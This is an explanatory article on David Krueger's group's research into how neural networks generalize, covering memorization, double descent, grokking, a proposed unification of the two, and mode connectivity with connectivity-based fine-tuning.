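# David Krueger's research on grokking, double descent and understanding deep learning

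## Krueger's work on how neural networks generalize

David Krueger is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Part of his research concerns how neural networks learn and why what they learn only sometimes carries over to new data. He took his doctorate at Montreal and Mila, led a research group at the University of Cambridge from 2021 to 2024, and then returned to Montreal. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, appointed him to a chair in 2025 and describes the aim of his work, in its profile *David Krueger*, as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI.

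The group's two best-known papers on generalization date from its years at Cambridge. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) proposed in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that these two unusual learning curves come from the same process. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether paths of low error connect networks that rely on different features of an image, and what that implies for retraining them. Both papers build on earlier ideas and observations, some of them Krueger's own.

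### Training, testing and the cow on the beach

To build a classifier that names the animal in a photograph, someone collects labelled photographs, sets a random portion aside as the test set, and trains a neural network on the rest, the training set. Training makes many small adjustments to the network's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output. Each adjustment is meant to lower the loss, a score that rises as the network's answers get worse. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

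Generalization is how well a trained model does on inputs outside its training set. Low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model generalizes, because the model may have memorized the examples. In the crudest case, a lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label would score perfectly on those photographs and be useless on any others. A model overfits when it does well on the training set and badly on the test set, usually because it has learned peculiarities of individual training examples.

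Suppose most of the cows in the collection stand on grass. A network could recognize them by their shape or by the green background. Both rules give similarly low loss on the training photographs, and both do well on the test photographs, which come from the same collection. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

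In-distribution generalization is success on new inputs from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution generalization is success on inputs that differ systematically from that data. Krueger's doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), cites an image recognizer that had learned to rely on grassy backgrounds and failed to recognize cows on beaches. Good results on in-distribution test photographs do not guarantee good results on beach photographs, and Krueger notes that no method can guarantee them without some assumption about how the new data will differ.

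Grokking and double descent are puzzling even though both occur when the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

### The U-shaped curve and the trouble with it

Statisticians long thought that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. A model with too few parameters cannot capture the structure in the data, so its test error is high. They expected more parameters to lower test error until the model began to overfit, or fit accidents of the training set, after which test error would rise again. The modeller's job was to find the size with the lowest test error. The same reasoning applied to training time, so modellers aimed to stop training before the network began to overfit. According to one standard textbook, a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

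Neural networks did not fit this picture. Practitioners routinely trained very large networks to zero training error and still got excellent test results. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorized them. A model with that much capacity should overfit real data badly. One possibility was that networks also memorize real data, but that this does little harm for reasons nobody understood.

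### Simple patterns first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested that possibility in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, on which Krueger was one of four joint first authors. They defined "memorization" as whatever networks do when trained on noise, and compared it with what the same networks do on real data. The data were two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). To create noise, they replaced either the images with random pixels or the true labels with random ones.

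If a network merely stored its examples, no example should be harder than another. To test this, the team trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. On real data, the network got many examples consistently right and many others consistently wrong. On random images, the counts looked like the result of repeated coin tosses. Real images evidently contain patterns that a network learns within one epoch, and some images fit those patterns better than others.

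Arpit and colleagues used the critical sample ratio to track how complicated the learned rule is later in training. A data point x is critical if some other point x̂ within a tiny distance of it, ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r, gets a different predicted class. The ratio is the fraction of points in a set that are critical. A high ratio means that the boundaries between classes pass close to many of the data points. For CIFAR-10 they set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice.

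The critical sample ratio was higher for networks trained on noise than for networks trained on real data, and in all cases it rose during training and then levelled off. The most informative runs used random labels on 20% to 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels too, while the ratio rose sharply. The network had learned the patterns that many examples share before it learned the exceptions.

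That ordering is the paper's main result. It does not really depend on the critical sample ratio, an indirect measure based on a search that can miss nearby points, because the early peak in held-out accuracy also shows it. However, the networks were small by later standards, and the definition of memorization is loose. Krueger mentions a sharper definition that Feldman and Zhang gave later, in which a model has memorized an example if it gets that example right only when the example is in the training set.

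Arpit and colleagues also found that when part of the MNIST training set was noise, larger networks did better on held-out digits. This contradicts the U-shaped curve, which implies that smaller networks should have done better. They guessed that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the real digits. Larger networks also did better on CIFAR-10 when the noise was random images, but when it was random labels, they found no relation between network size and held-out accuracy.

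They also looked at regularization, techniques that discourage overfitting. For each technique at each strength, they trained one network on CIFAR-10 with random labels and another with the true labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, sharply reduced how much of the random labelling a network could fit but barely reduced performance with the true labels. Dropout combined with adversarial training (training on images slightly altered to mislead the network) worked best. Zhang and colleagues had argued that regularization is not the main reason networks generalize. The new results are compatible with that but show that regularization can slow memorization selectively.

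The thesis reprints the paper and lists Krueger's contributions. He conceived the original workshop version and was its sole first author. He also devised and ran the 100-start experiment and the experiments on network size, and did more of the writing than anyone else.

### Double descent

A year later, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the U-shaped curve to larger models and found that test error falls again, a pattern they named double descent. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with a two-layer model in which only the second layer learns, and gradually increased its number of features. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could just barely fit every training example and its predictions were worthless. Beyond this point, which they call the interpolation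 threshold, test error dropped again and ended up below the lowest point of the original U.

Their explanation is inductive bias. At the threshold, a model can fit all the data in essentially one way, and the resulting curve may be wildly contorted. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to produce a smooth curve. They illustrated this by fitting ten data points with two models, one with 40 features and one with 4,000. Both passed through all ten points, but the norm of the coefficients (roughly, how sharply the fitted curve swings) was about 695 for the smaller model and 159 for the larger.

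Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, at many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Test error fell, rose and fell again as the networks got wider, a pattern called model-wise double descent. In a large network of fixed size, test error also fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again over the course of training. This is epoch-wise double descent, and in some runs the final error was lower than the first minimum. In medium-sized networks, which barely fit the data by the end of training, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve.

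To cover both versions, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that T can fit with an average training error of at most ε:

EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }, where S is a random training set of n examples.

EMC increases with the size of the network and the length of training. Their hypothesis is that more complexity helps when EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, and may hurt when the two are about equal. This implies that extra data can also hurt, because it moves the range where the two are about equal towards larger models, and a given model may then be in that range. In a translation task, some models did worse with four and a half times as many examples. They acknowledge that the hypothesis is informal, since they set ε to 0.1 by rule of thumb and don't precisely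 define "well below" or "well above".

How much double descent matters in practice is open to dispute. It is strongest when some training labels are wrong, and the epoch-wise experiments relied on such label noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is not expected when training uses early stopping, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that versions of it in physics and statistics date back about three decades, and that plain linear models show it too. These points do not restore the view that test error follows a single U-shaped curve, but they suggest that double descent is more useful for testing theories of generalization than for guiding the training of a large model.

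### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported something more extreme. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps round to 3. There are 9,312 division problems modulo 97, and the network was trained on half of them and tested on the other half. Each number was given as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

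The network solved almost every training problem within 1,000 training steps. On the held-out problems, it did no better than guessing and barely improved until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on those problems then rose, and was nearly perfect by around step 1,000,000. Grokking is when a model fits its training set perfectly but fails on the test set, then succeeds on the test set much later.

Anyone relying on the U-shaped curve would have stopped the run hundreds of thousands of steps too early and concluded that the network could only memorize. Double descent starts with a period of useful learning. This run had almost no such period, and the network eventually generalized even though neither it nor the data had been changed.

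Power and colleagues saw the delay mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On a related task, multiplying permutations, a network trained on 25% to 30% of the data took 40% to 50% longer to generalize for each percentage point of data removed. Weight decay, a constant pull on all parameters towards zero, more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other adjustments they tried. They also noticed that in the division experiment the loss on held-out problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, which is itself a double descent.

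It is less clear whether we can learn anything from grokking about networks trained on natural data. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a somewhat non-standard set-up and in a weaker form.

### Who did the work

By the time researchers first reported grokking, Krueger was running his own group, and students and collaborators led most of its research. In a January 2023 episode of the podcast The Inside View, he said that "agenda" was too grand a word for what the group had. He said he had looked for talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the safety problem, put them together, and waited to see what would happen. So the two Cambridge papers are better read as separate projects on a common topic than as stages of a plan.

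According to the statement of contributions in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Ekdeep Singh Lubana (Michigan, Harvard and the company NTT Research) led the theory, wrote the main draft, and led the experiments jointly with Eric Bigelow. The project began in discussions between Lubana, Krueger and Hidenori Tanaka. Krueger and Lubana came up with the reason for studying fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network on a smaller dataset), and Krueger helped design the experiments and refine the text. The grokking paper lists Xander Davies of Harvard and Lauro Langosco of Cambridge first and Krueger last.

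## Grokking and double descent as patterns learned at different speeds

Power and colleagues suspected that grokking was not a form of double descent. In some of their runs, the second fall in test loss came tens of thousands of epochs after the network had fitted its training set, much later than in the double descent experiments. Test loss rose before this second fall, but they saw no corresponding dip in test accuracy.

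Davies and colleagues took the opposite view in a paper presented at a workshop on machine learning safety in 2022 and posted online in March 2023. They argued that grokking and epoch-wise double descent both happen because the network first learns patterns that generalize poorly, which are then overtaken by patterns it learns more slowly but that generalize well. They also argued that enlarging a network should have much the same effect as training it for longer.

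A pattern here is one of several ways a network classifies inputs. An image network might recognize some cows by their shape and others by the grass around them, and memorize the rest. Arpit and colleagues had found that networks learn widely shared patterns before they memorize exceptions. Davies and colleagues add that networks may learn some of the best patterns last, after memorizing.

Other researchers had already explained epoch-wise double descent by differences in learning speed. Heckel and Yilmaz, whom Davies and colleagues cite, eliminated it in 2020 by adjusting the step sizes of different layers so that they learned at the same speed. Stephenson and Lee avoided it in 2021 by removing the slow features or speeding them up. Davies and colleagues saw a parallel in work on grokking by Liu and others, who made a network generalize sooner by giving its first layer a higher learning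 rate than the later ones. The parallel is suggestive because changing the relative speeds changed the learning curve in both cases.

### The pattern-learning model

The probability that pattern i classifies a training example correctly at time t follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i(t − b_i)))

Here γ_i is the maximum share of training examples that the pattern can handle. The share reaches half of this maximum at time b_i, and α_i sets how steeply it rises.

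The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The model treats the patterns as independent of one another, so training accuracy is

acc_train(t) = 1 − (1 − p_1(t)) × (1 − p_2(t)) × … × (1 − p_n(t))

For test accuracy, each pattern needs one more number, g_i, which is how often it is right on new inputs. Take any set A of patterns. P_A(t) is the probability that the patterns in A, and no others, succeed on a training example, and G(A) is the average of their g values. Then

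acc_test(t) = Σ_A P_A(t) × G(A)

with the sum running over all possible sets. In other words, when several patterns work on the same kind of example, they have an equal say on new ones. The exception is a preferred pattern, which decides the answer on new inputs wherever it applies. If pattern k is preferred, G(A) is simply g_k for every set A that contains k. This rule represents the network's inductive bias.

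Davies and colleagues use three patterns. The heuristic pattern is learned fast and generalizes well. The overfitting pattern is learned a little more slowly, generalizes badly, and soon covers the whole training set. The slow pattern generalizes well and is preferred.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the heuristic pattern succeeds on 0.6 of the training examples and has a g of 0.9. Test accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The model next learns an overfitting pattern that succeeds on every training example but has a g of only 0.1. Training accuracy rises to 1. Both patterns succeed on 0.6 of the examples, where their average g is 0.5, and only the overfitting pattern succeeds on the other 0.4. Test accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Finally, the slow pattern reaches a success rate of 0.7, with a g of 0.9. It now determines the prediction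 in 0.7 of cases, and the earlier mixture determines the rest, so test accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.732. Test error has fallen, risen and fallen again, which is double descent.

Grokking results when the heuristic pattern is removed, the slow pattern reaches a success rate of 1 with a g of 1, and the overfitting pattern has a g of 0.01, about the chance of guessing correctly among 97 answers. While only the overfitting pattern is present, training accuracy is 1 and test accuracy is 0.01. Test accuracy is 1 once the slow pattern has fully developed.

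That last step depends on the preference rule. Without it, the two patterns are weighted equally, and test accuracy stops at about one half. The double descent example still shows double descent without the rule, but more weakly, with test accuracy recovering from 0.34 to about 0.51. So the model assumes the preference that an explanation of grokking would need to account for.

The model is also very flexible. It has three patterns with four adjustable numbers each, all twelve set by hand, and Davies and colleagues can turn one curve into the other by changing only the ceilings of the heuristic and slow patterns. This shows that a single mechanism could produce both curves, but not that it does so in real networks. They also acknowledge that it is odd for the modeled network's accuracy on an input to depend on whether that input was in the training set, since a real network has no access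 to that information, but they include the dependence as a simple way to represent overfitting.

### Model-wise grokking

The claim about model size is easier to test because it predicts something nobody had reported. If size acts like training time, grokking should also appear as networks get larger. Davies and colleagues tested this on the division problems modulo 97 from the original grokking experiment. Their default network was a two-layer transformer of width 128. They varied the embedding dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol, and typically trained for 400,000 steps.

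The results matched the prediction. Among networks trained for 400,000 steps, test loss fell as size increased, rose steeply around the size at which networks began to fit the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy caught up with training accuracy only at larger sizes. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients. It credits Davies and colleagues with the first demonstration of model-wise grokking.

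This is the best evidence in the paper, but it may only show that larger networks grok sooner. If they do, then at a fixed number of steps the large networks will have generalized while the medium-sized ones are still memorizing, whatever causes grokking. The result is consistent with the idea that a larger network can substitute for longer training, but it gives little evidence about which patterns are involved.

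The experiments are also relevant to one of Power and colleagues' reasons for distinguishing the two phenomena. Test accuracy does dip, though the dip is hard to see. Early in training, the network learns that 0 divided by anything is 0. This fits the model's definition of a heuristic pattern, since the network learns it quickly and it always works on new examples. The number of correct test answers briefly peaked at 96, which is what a network would score if it got every such problem right and guessed on the rest.

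Accuracy on the other test problems then fell below chance, which Davies and colleagues think is a side effect of memorizing. For any nonzero dividend, each possible answer occurs exactly once, so an answer the network saw with that dividend in training is never correct for a test problem with the same dividend. A network that repeats those answers will do worse than one that guesses at random. Power and colleagues' original curves show the same small bump.

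Their other reason was the long delay. The pattern model can produce a delay of any length, because the slow pattern can be learned arbitrarily late. But it doesn't predict how long the delay should be.

Weight decay also poses a difficulty for the view that both phenomena consist of a slow pattern overtaking a fast one. In earlier work on double descent, it limited capacity and could stop a network from learning the slower features, but in grokking it makes the network generalize sooner. Davies and colleagues speculate that in grokking, weight decay mainly hinders memorization, which makes the better solution easier to learn. They did not test this, and all of their experiments used a single toy task.

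### Why the slow pattern might win

Later in 2023, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a reason for the preference that Davies and colleagues had assumed. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, they think of a grokking network as containing two competing circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Training pushes a network to give the correct answer a high score, which generally takes large parameters, while weight decay shrinks the parameters. The circuit that produces higher scores from smaller parameters, which they call more efficient, therefore strengthens relative to the other.

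A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit already handles the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Above that size, the network should eventually rely on the generalizing circuit, even though it learns that circuit more slowly.

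Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict behaviour that nobody had reported. They expected a network that had already grokked to go back to memorizing if it was trained further on a dataset below the critical size, which they called ungrokking. When they tried this on addition modulo 113, test accuracy fell to near zero. The drop began at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted. They also expected that a network trained close to the critical size might generalize late and only partly. In 200 runs near that size, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%.

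Varma and colleagues describe the paper by Davies and colleagues as the work most closely related to theirs, and efficiency as a concrete version of that paper's inductive bias. Their account makes the unification's explanation of grokking more precise and better supported, but it doesn't directly address double descent. It is also incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

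Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to model size in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers of many sizes on the same addition task and found that larger networks can memorize more examples but need fewer training examples for the generalizing circuit to dominate.

This implies that model-wise double descent should appear only when training data is scarce. A very small network cannot memorize everything, so it has to learn part of the general rule. A medium-sized network can memorize the whole training set, and there is too little data to make it learn the rule instead, so it fails on new problems. A large network memorizes first and then groks. With 2,600 training examples, networks with a hidden size (a measure of width) of 24 to 40 scored zero on held-out problems, while smaller and larger ones did better. With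 3,000 examples, accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it rose steadily with network size. A harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113, deepened the dip at 3,000 examples, as predicted.

This work supports the unification more directly than any other later work, since one mechanism produces grokking and double descent in the same networks. Huang and colleagues also saw model-wise grokking. But they write that the proposed equivalence of model size and training time "remains to be empirically verified", and their results complicate it. The parameters grew as the smallest networks generalized, but shrank during grokking. The early rise in accuracy also seems to come from the same general rule as the late one, not from a separate quick heuristic. The fast and slow patterns of Davies and colleagues may therefore poorly describe what changes with model size, at least on this task.

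### Whether double descent has the same cause

Both of these studies used modular arithmetic. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, looked for a common signature in other tasks. They approximated a trained network's predictions as the sum of the small changes made to them during training. Under this approximation, each prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels (plus a term that does not depend on them), and the weights indicate how complicated the learned function is. If s(x) is the list of weights for input x and there are n training examples, the number of effective parameters on a set of inputs is n times the average of ‖s(x)‖². A prediction that averages all the labels equally has one effective parameter, and a prediction that copies a single label has n.

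They measured effective parameters separately on training and test inputs. In a double descent experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, effective parameters on the training inputs kept rising as the network got wider, but those on the test inputs began to fall once the network was large enough to fit all the training data. The two measures also diverged in two examples of grokking, at about the time test error improved.

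This supports the view that grokking and double descent have something in common, because in both the network ends up treating new inputs more simply than the ones it has memorized. But this is a correlation and doesn't show that the network learned anything at different speeds. One of the grokking examples is also a problem for the efficiency account, because the network generalized late while its parameters were growing. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) adds similar support by reporting that the point at which a grokking network reaches perfect training accuracy lines up with the start of the second descent in double descent.

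The most serious challenge came from *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers split each network into an encoder, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns that representation into an answer. They then tracked how well each part performed during training.

On three algorithmic tasks, the results resembled Davies and colleagues' account. The readout quickly adapted to the training examples while the encoder improved slowly. But roughly 5% to 50% of the encoder's improvement on test inputs, depending on the task and the type of network, came before test accuracy began to rise. So the slow pattern in grokking seems to be real, and it develops gradually while test accuracy is still flat. The sigmoid in the pattern model allows for this.

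Double descent looked different in Chou and colleagues' study of an epoch-wise example with deliberately wrong labels. The representation got worse while test accuracy fell, and the wrong labels increasingly drove the changes to the readout as accuracy recovered. Removing the wrong labels also removed the double descent. If this is right, the second descent did not come from a slow, well-generalizing pattern taking over, which contradicts the claim that grokking and double descent share the same dynamics. But this is only one example, and it doesn't explain why changing the learning speeds removed double descent in earlier experiments.

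Chou and colleagues also re-examined the best-known case of grokking on handwritten digits, from *Omnigrok*. That experiment used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and multiplied the network's initial parameters by more than four. Test accuracy ended at about 80%, while a support vector machine, a much older method, easily gets close to 98% on the same task. The network's representation got worse early in training, so part of what looked like late generalization was recovery from a bad start. With ordinary settings, the delay in generalization vanished. This also weakens the evidence from Jeffares and colleagues, because one of their two grokking examples was adapted from this experiment.

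Researchers still don't agree on an explanation for grokking and double descent. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews several attempts to unify them, including the proposal about learning speeds, and finds no consensus on what happens when the training data contains noise.

### Do these phenomena matter in practice?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a position paper by Jeffares and van der Schaar, objects that even a correct explanation of grokking and double descent might have little value if these phenomena hardly ever occur outside experiments designed to produce them. They note that grokking typically appears on small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings had so far failed. Grokking also looks more abrupt in plots of accuracy than in plots of loss.

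Jeffares and van der Schaar use a parody to show the danger of explaining such curiosities after the fact. They count how many of a network's parameters are prime numbers after rounding, and show that this count tracks test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking. The result is a "unified theory" of both that is accurate but useless. The pattern model is open to some of the same criticism, since its twelve numbers can be set to match curves that people had already seen. It does better than the parody because it led to a new prediction, model-wise grokking, which turned out to be correct. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these phenomena, but to use them to test broad theories of how networks learn, which is roughly what Davies and colleagues were trying to do.

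*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, by Andrew Gordon Wilson, makes a different objection and does not address grokking. Wilson argues that double descent needs no special theory. Like Belkin and colleagues, Wilson explains it by a preference for simple solutions, and adds that these take up a larger share of the settings that fit the data as a model grows. Linear models are a problem for any account based on learning speed, because they can be solved in a single calculation, with no training over time, and still show model-wise double descent. Differences in learning speed therefore cannot be necessary for that version of the phenomenon. The only part of the unification that still applies there is the preference for some solutions over others, which the pattern model assumes.

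Researchers have found something in language models that resembles grokking, though not quite as Power and colleagues described it, which makes it harder to defend the claim that grokking is confined to toy problems. Language models see most of their training text a few times at most, so there is usually no long period in which a model has fitted its whole training set and continues training. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that grokking across the whole dataset "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". The model memorizes different data at different times. But within particular groups of data, performance on related benchmark tasks jumped well after the training loss on that group had levelled off.

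Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found something similar for grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point and identified the short phrase in each pair responsible for the difference. This let them study how a model's grasp of a rule related to its earlier exposure to such phrases. For five grammatical phenomena, the model generalized only after a delay. After that delay, its internal representations also became better predictors of whether a sentence was grammatical.

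These results suggest that delayed generalization happens in ordinary training, but one skill at a time, so an overall loss curve would not show it. That makes the topic more relevant to large models than the position paper suggested. The results give weaker support to the pattern-learning account, because a model can learn a skill late without the skill replacing an earlier, memorized solution.

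## What fine-tuning changes in a trained network

A grokking network eventually replaces a bad solution with a good one while training on the same data. Developers who discover that a network has learned a bad rule usually try the quicker method of fine-tuning it on a smaller set of better examples. If it recognizes cows by the grass, they might fine-tune it on photographs of cows without grass. Lubana and colleagues studied the geometry of the network's parameters to find out whether fine-tuning replaces the rule.

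### Paths between trained networks

A network with a million parameters corresponds to a point in a million-dimensional space. Every point has a loss on a given dataset, so we can picture a landscape in which height is loss. A minimizer is a point where the loss is very low. Training the same network twice from different random starting points leads to two different minimizers. Earlier researchers had found that simple paths of low loss often join these minimizers, a property called mode connectivity.

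Suppose a path γ(t) runs from minimizer θ₁ at t = 0 to minimizer θ₂ at t = 1. The two are connected along it if, at every point,

L(γ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) L(θ₁) + t L(θ₂)

In other words, the loss never rises above the line between the losses at the two ends. Such a rise is a loss barrier. Lubana and colleagues studied two kinds of path:

- Linear: γ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂
- Quadratic: γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

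The endpoints determine the linear path, and its midpoint is the average of the two networks' parameters. The quadratic path bends towards an extra point, θ₁₂, which the researchers train until the loss is low all along the curve. This makes low-loss quadratic paths much easier to find than linear ones.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives a network that computes exactly the same function but sits at a different point in the loss landscape. Two networks might therefore look disconnected only because their neurons are in a different order. To account for this, Lubana and colleagues also tested linear paths after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could.

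### When two networks count as similar

To compare mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues imagine changing one attribute of an input and leaving the rest alone, for example by moving a cow from grass to sand. A network is invariant to this intervention if its average loss stays the same when the attribute takes random values:

L(D) = E_α[L(D with the attribute set to α)]

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. A network that relies on shape is invariant to changes of background, but one that relies on background is not, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar even if both fit the training data. Despite the name, this definition concerns only which attributes affect a network's performance, so two networks could do quite different calculations internally and still count as similar.

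Changing only the background of a real photograph is hard, so the researchers inserted artificial cues. In CIFAR-10 images, they placed a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the first digit of the class number set the box's colour and the second set its position. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing that indicated the class. Networks learn such cues very easily and rely on them more than on the image's own features, which are harder to learn.

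They trained ResNet-18 and another image network, VGG-13, with the cue present in different proportions of the images. They then tested both networks with the cue kept, removed or randomized, and with the image swapped for a random one but the cue kept. In the last test, a picture of a plane might be replaced by one of a cat while the box still indicates "plane", so a network that answers "plane" is relying on the box.

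Quadratic paths of low loss connected networks trained with the cue to networks trained without it, but linear paths did not, even after reordering their neurons. Earlier theory guarantees that some low-loss path exists between networks with slightly more neurons than they need. But networks at different points along the quadratic paths responded differently to the altered images, so the mechanism changed.

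### What a linear path implies

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if their minimizers cannot be linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons. They also warn that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a bad rule in place, because a fine-tuned network usually stays linearly connected to the original, as Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2020.

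The warning relies on the converse of the conjecture, that linearly connected networks share their mechanisms. The conjecture doesn't imply this, because it is only about pairs of networks with no linear path between them.

The paper presents a theorem as proof of the conjecture for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, but the theorem proves the converse. The paper measures an attribute's complexity by how many linear pieces a network needs to separate the classes with it. If the loss is zero everywhere along a linear path between two networks, the same neurons must be active in both for every input. Networks that use attributes of different complexity activate their neurons at different rates, so no reordering of the neurons can make their activations match, and the networks cannot be linearly connected.

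This result supports the warning, but it covers only a toy setting and attributes of different complexity, so for realistic networks the warning rests on experiments. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that networks with different mechanisms could be linearly connected if the mechanisms are about equally complex. For instance, any two exact solutions of a purely linear model are connected, whichever attributes they use. Lubana and colleagues regard such exceptions as mainly theoretical.

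In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found related evidence in text classifiers. They fine-tuned many models on each of three language tasks, and the models formed clusters, with linear connections within clusters and large barriers between them. The clusters corresponded to different ways of generalizing. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster behaved on unfamiliar data as if they ignored word order, while models in another used shortcuts based on syntax. The link between connectivity and mechanism therefore appears even without inserted cues such as artificial boxes.

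### When fine-tuning removed the cue

To test the warning, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without cues. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the networks generally stayed linearly connected to the originals and kept relying on the cue whenever it was present.

Fine-tuning did change the mechanism in two situations. The first was when a large learning rate carried the network across a loss barrier. However, such large adjustments also destroy much of what the network has already learned, which removes most of the benefit of starting from a trained network. The second was when the cue had predicted the label perfectly in the original training. The network had then learned nothing useful about the images themselves, so it had to learn a new rule once the cue was gone.

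Lubana and colleagues then designed a method to change the mechanism deliberately, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It minimizes a loss with three terms:

L_CBFT = L_CE + L_B + (1/K) L_I

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, which lack the cue. L_B, the barrier loss, is the average of |1 − L(γ(t))| over random points on the linear path back to the original network, measured on images with the cue. It pushes the loss on that path up towards 1, so that the new network is no longer linearly connected to the old one. L_I, the invariance loss, is the sum, over the K classes, of the squared distance between the network's average internal representations of the class with and without the cue. It pushes the network to treat the two kinds of image alike.

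They tested this by training ResNet-18 on 47,500 images and then fine-tuning it on 2,500 clean ones. The table gives test accuracy for the easiest CIFAR-10 setting, where 60% of the original training images had the cue, and the hardest CIFAR-100 setting, where 90% did. Ordinary fine-tuning used a medium learning rate.

| Data and method | No cue | Cue kept | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
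| CIFAR-10, 60% cue: ordinary | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% cue: CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% cue: ordinary | 25.2% | 79.2% | 9.79% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% cue: CBFT | 28.5% | 72.9% | 23.2% | 46.0% |

The CIFAR-10 result for ordinary fine-tuning shows why a good score on clean images can mislead. The network classified 75.7% of them correctly, but when a box pointed to the wrong class, it usually predicted that class. Two published methods for removing reliance on such cues did little better, scoring 36.3% and 21.0% with the cue randomized. After CBFT, the box had little effect on the network's predictions. CBFT also kept much of the benefit of the original training, since a new network trained on the 2,500 clean images alone reached only 47.5% accuracy.

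In the CIFAR-100 setting, accuracy after CBFT was still 72.9% with the cue and 28.5% without it, so the paper's description of CBFT's representations as "completely invariant" to the cues is too strong. CBFT also requires the developer to know which attribute is spurious and to have images both with and without it.

In tests that removed one of the two extra terms, the barrier's importance varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, either term alone achieved most of the improvement. On CIFAR-100 with 60% cue data, the barrier was essential. Accuracy with the image randomized was 81.6% without it and 14.6% with full CBFT. On Dominoes, using the barrier without the invariance loss often taught the network a different but no better mechanism, which was to avoid the class that the cue indicated.

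### Wrappers

These tests vary the input and observe the output. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked inside the network to see what fine-tuning had changed. Krueger was the main senior adviser, and Lubana was one of the three joint first authors.

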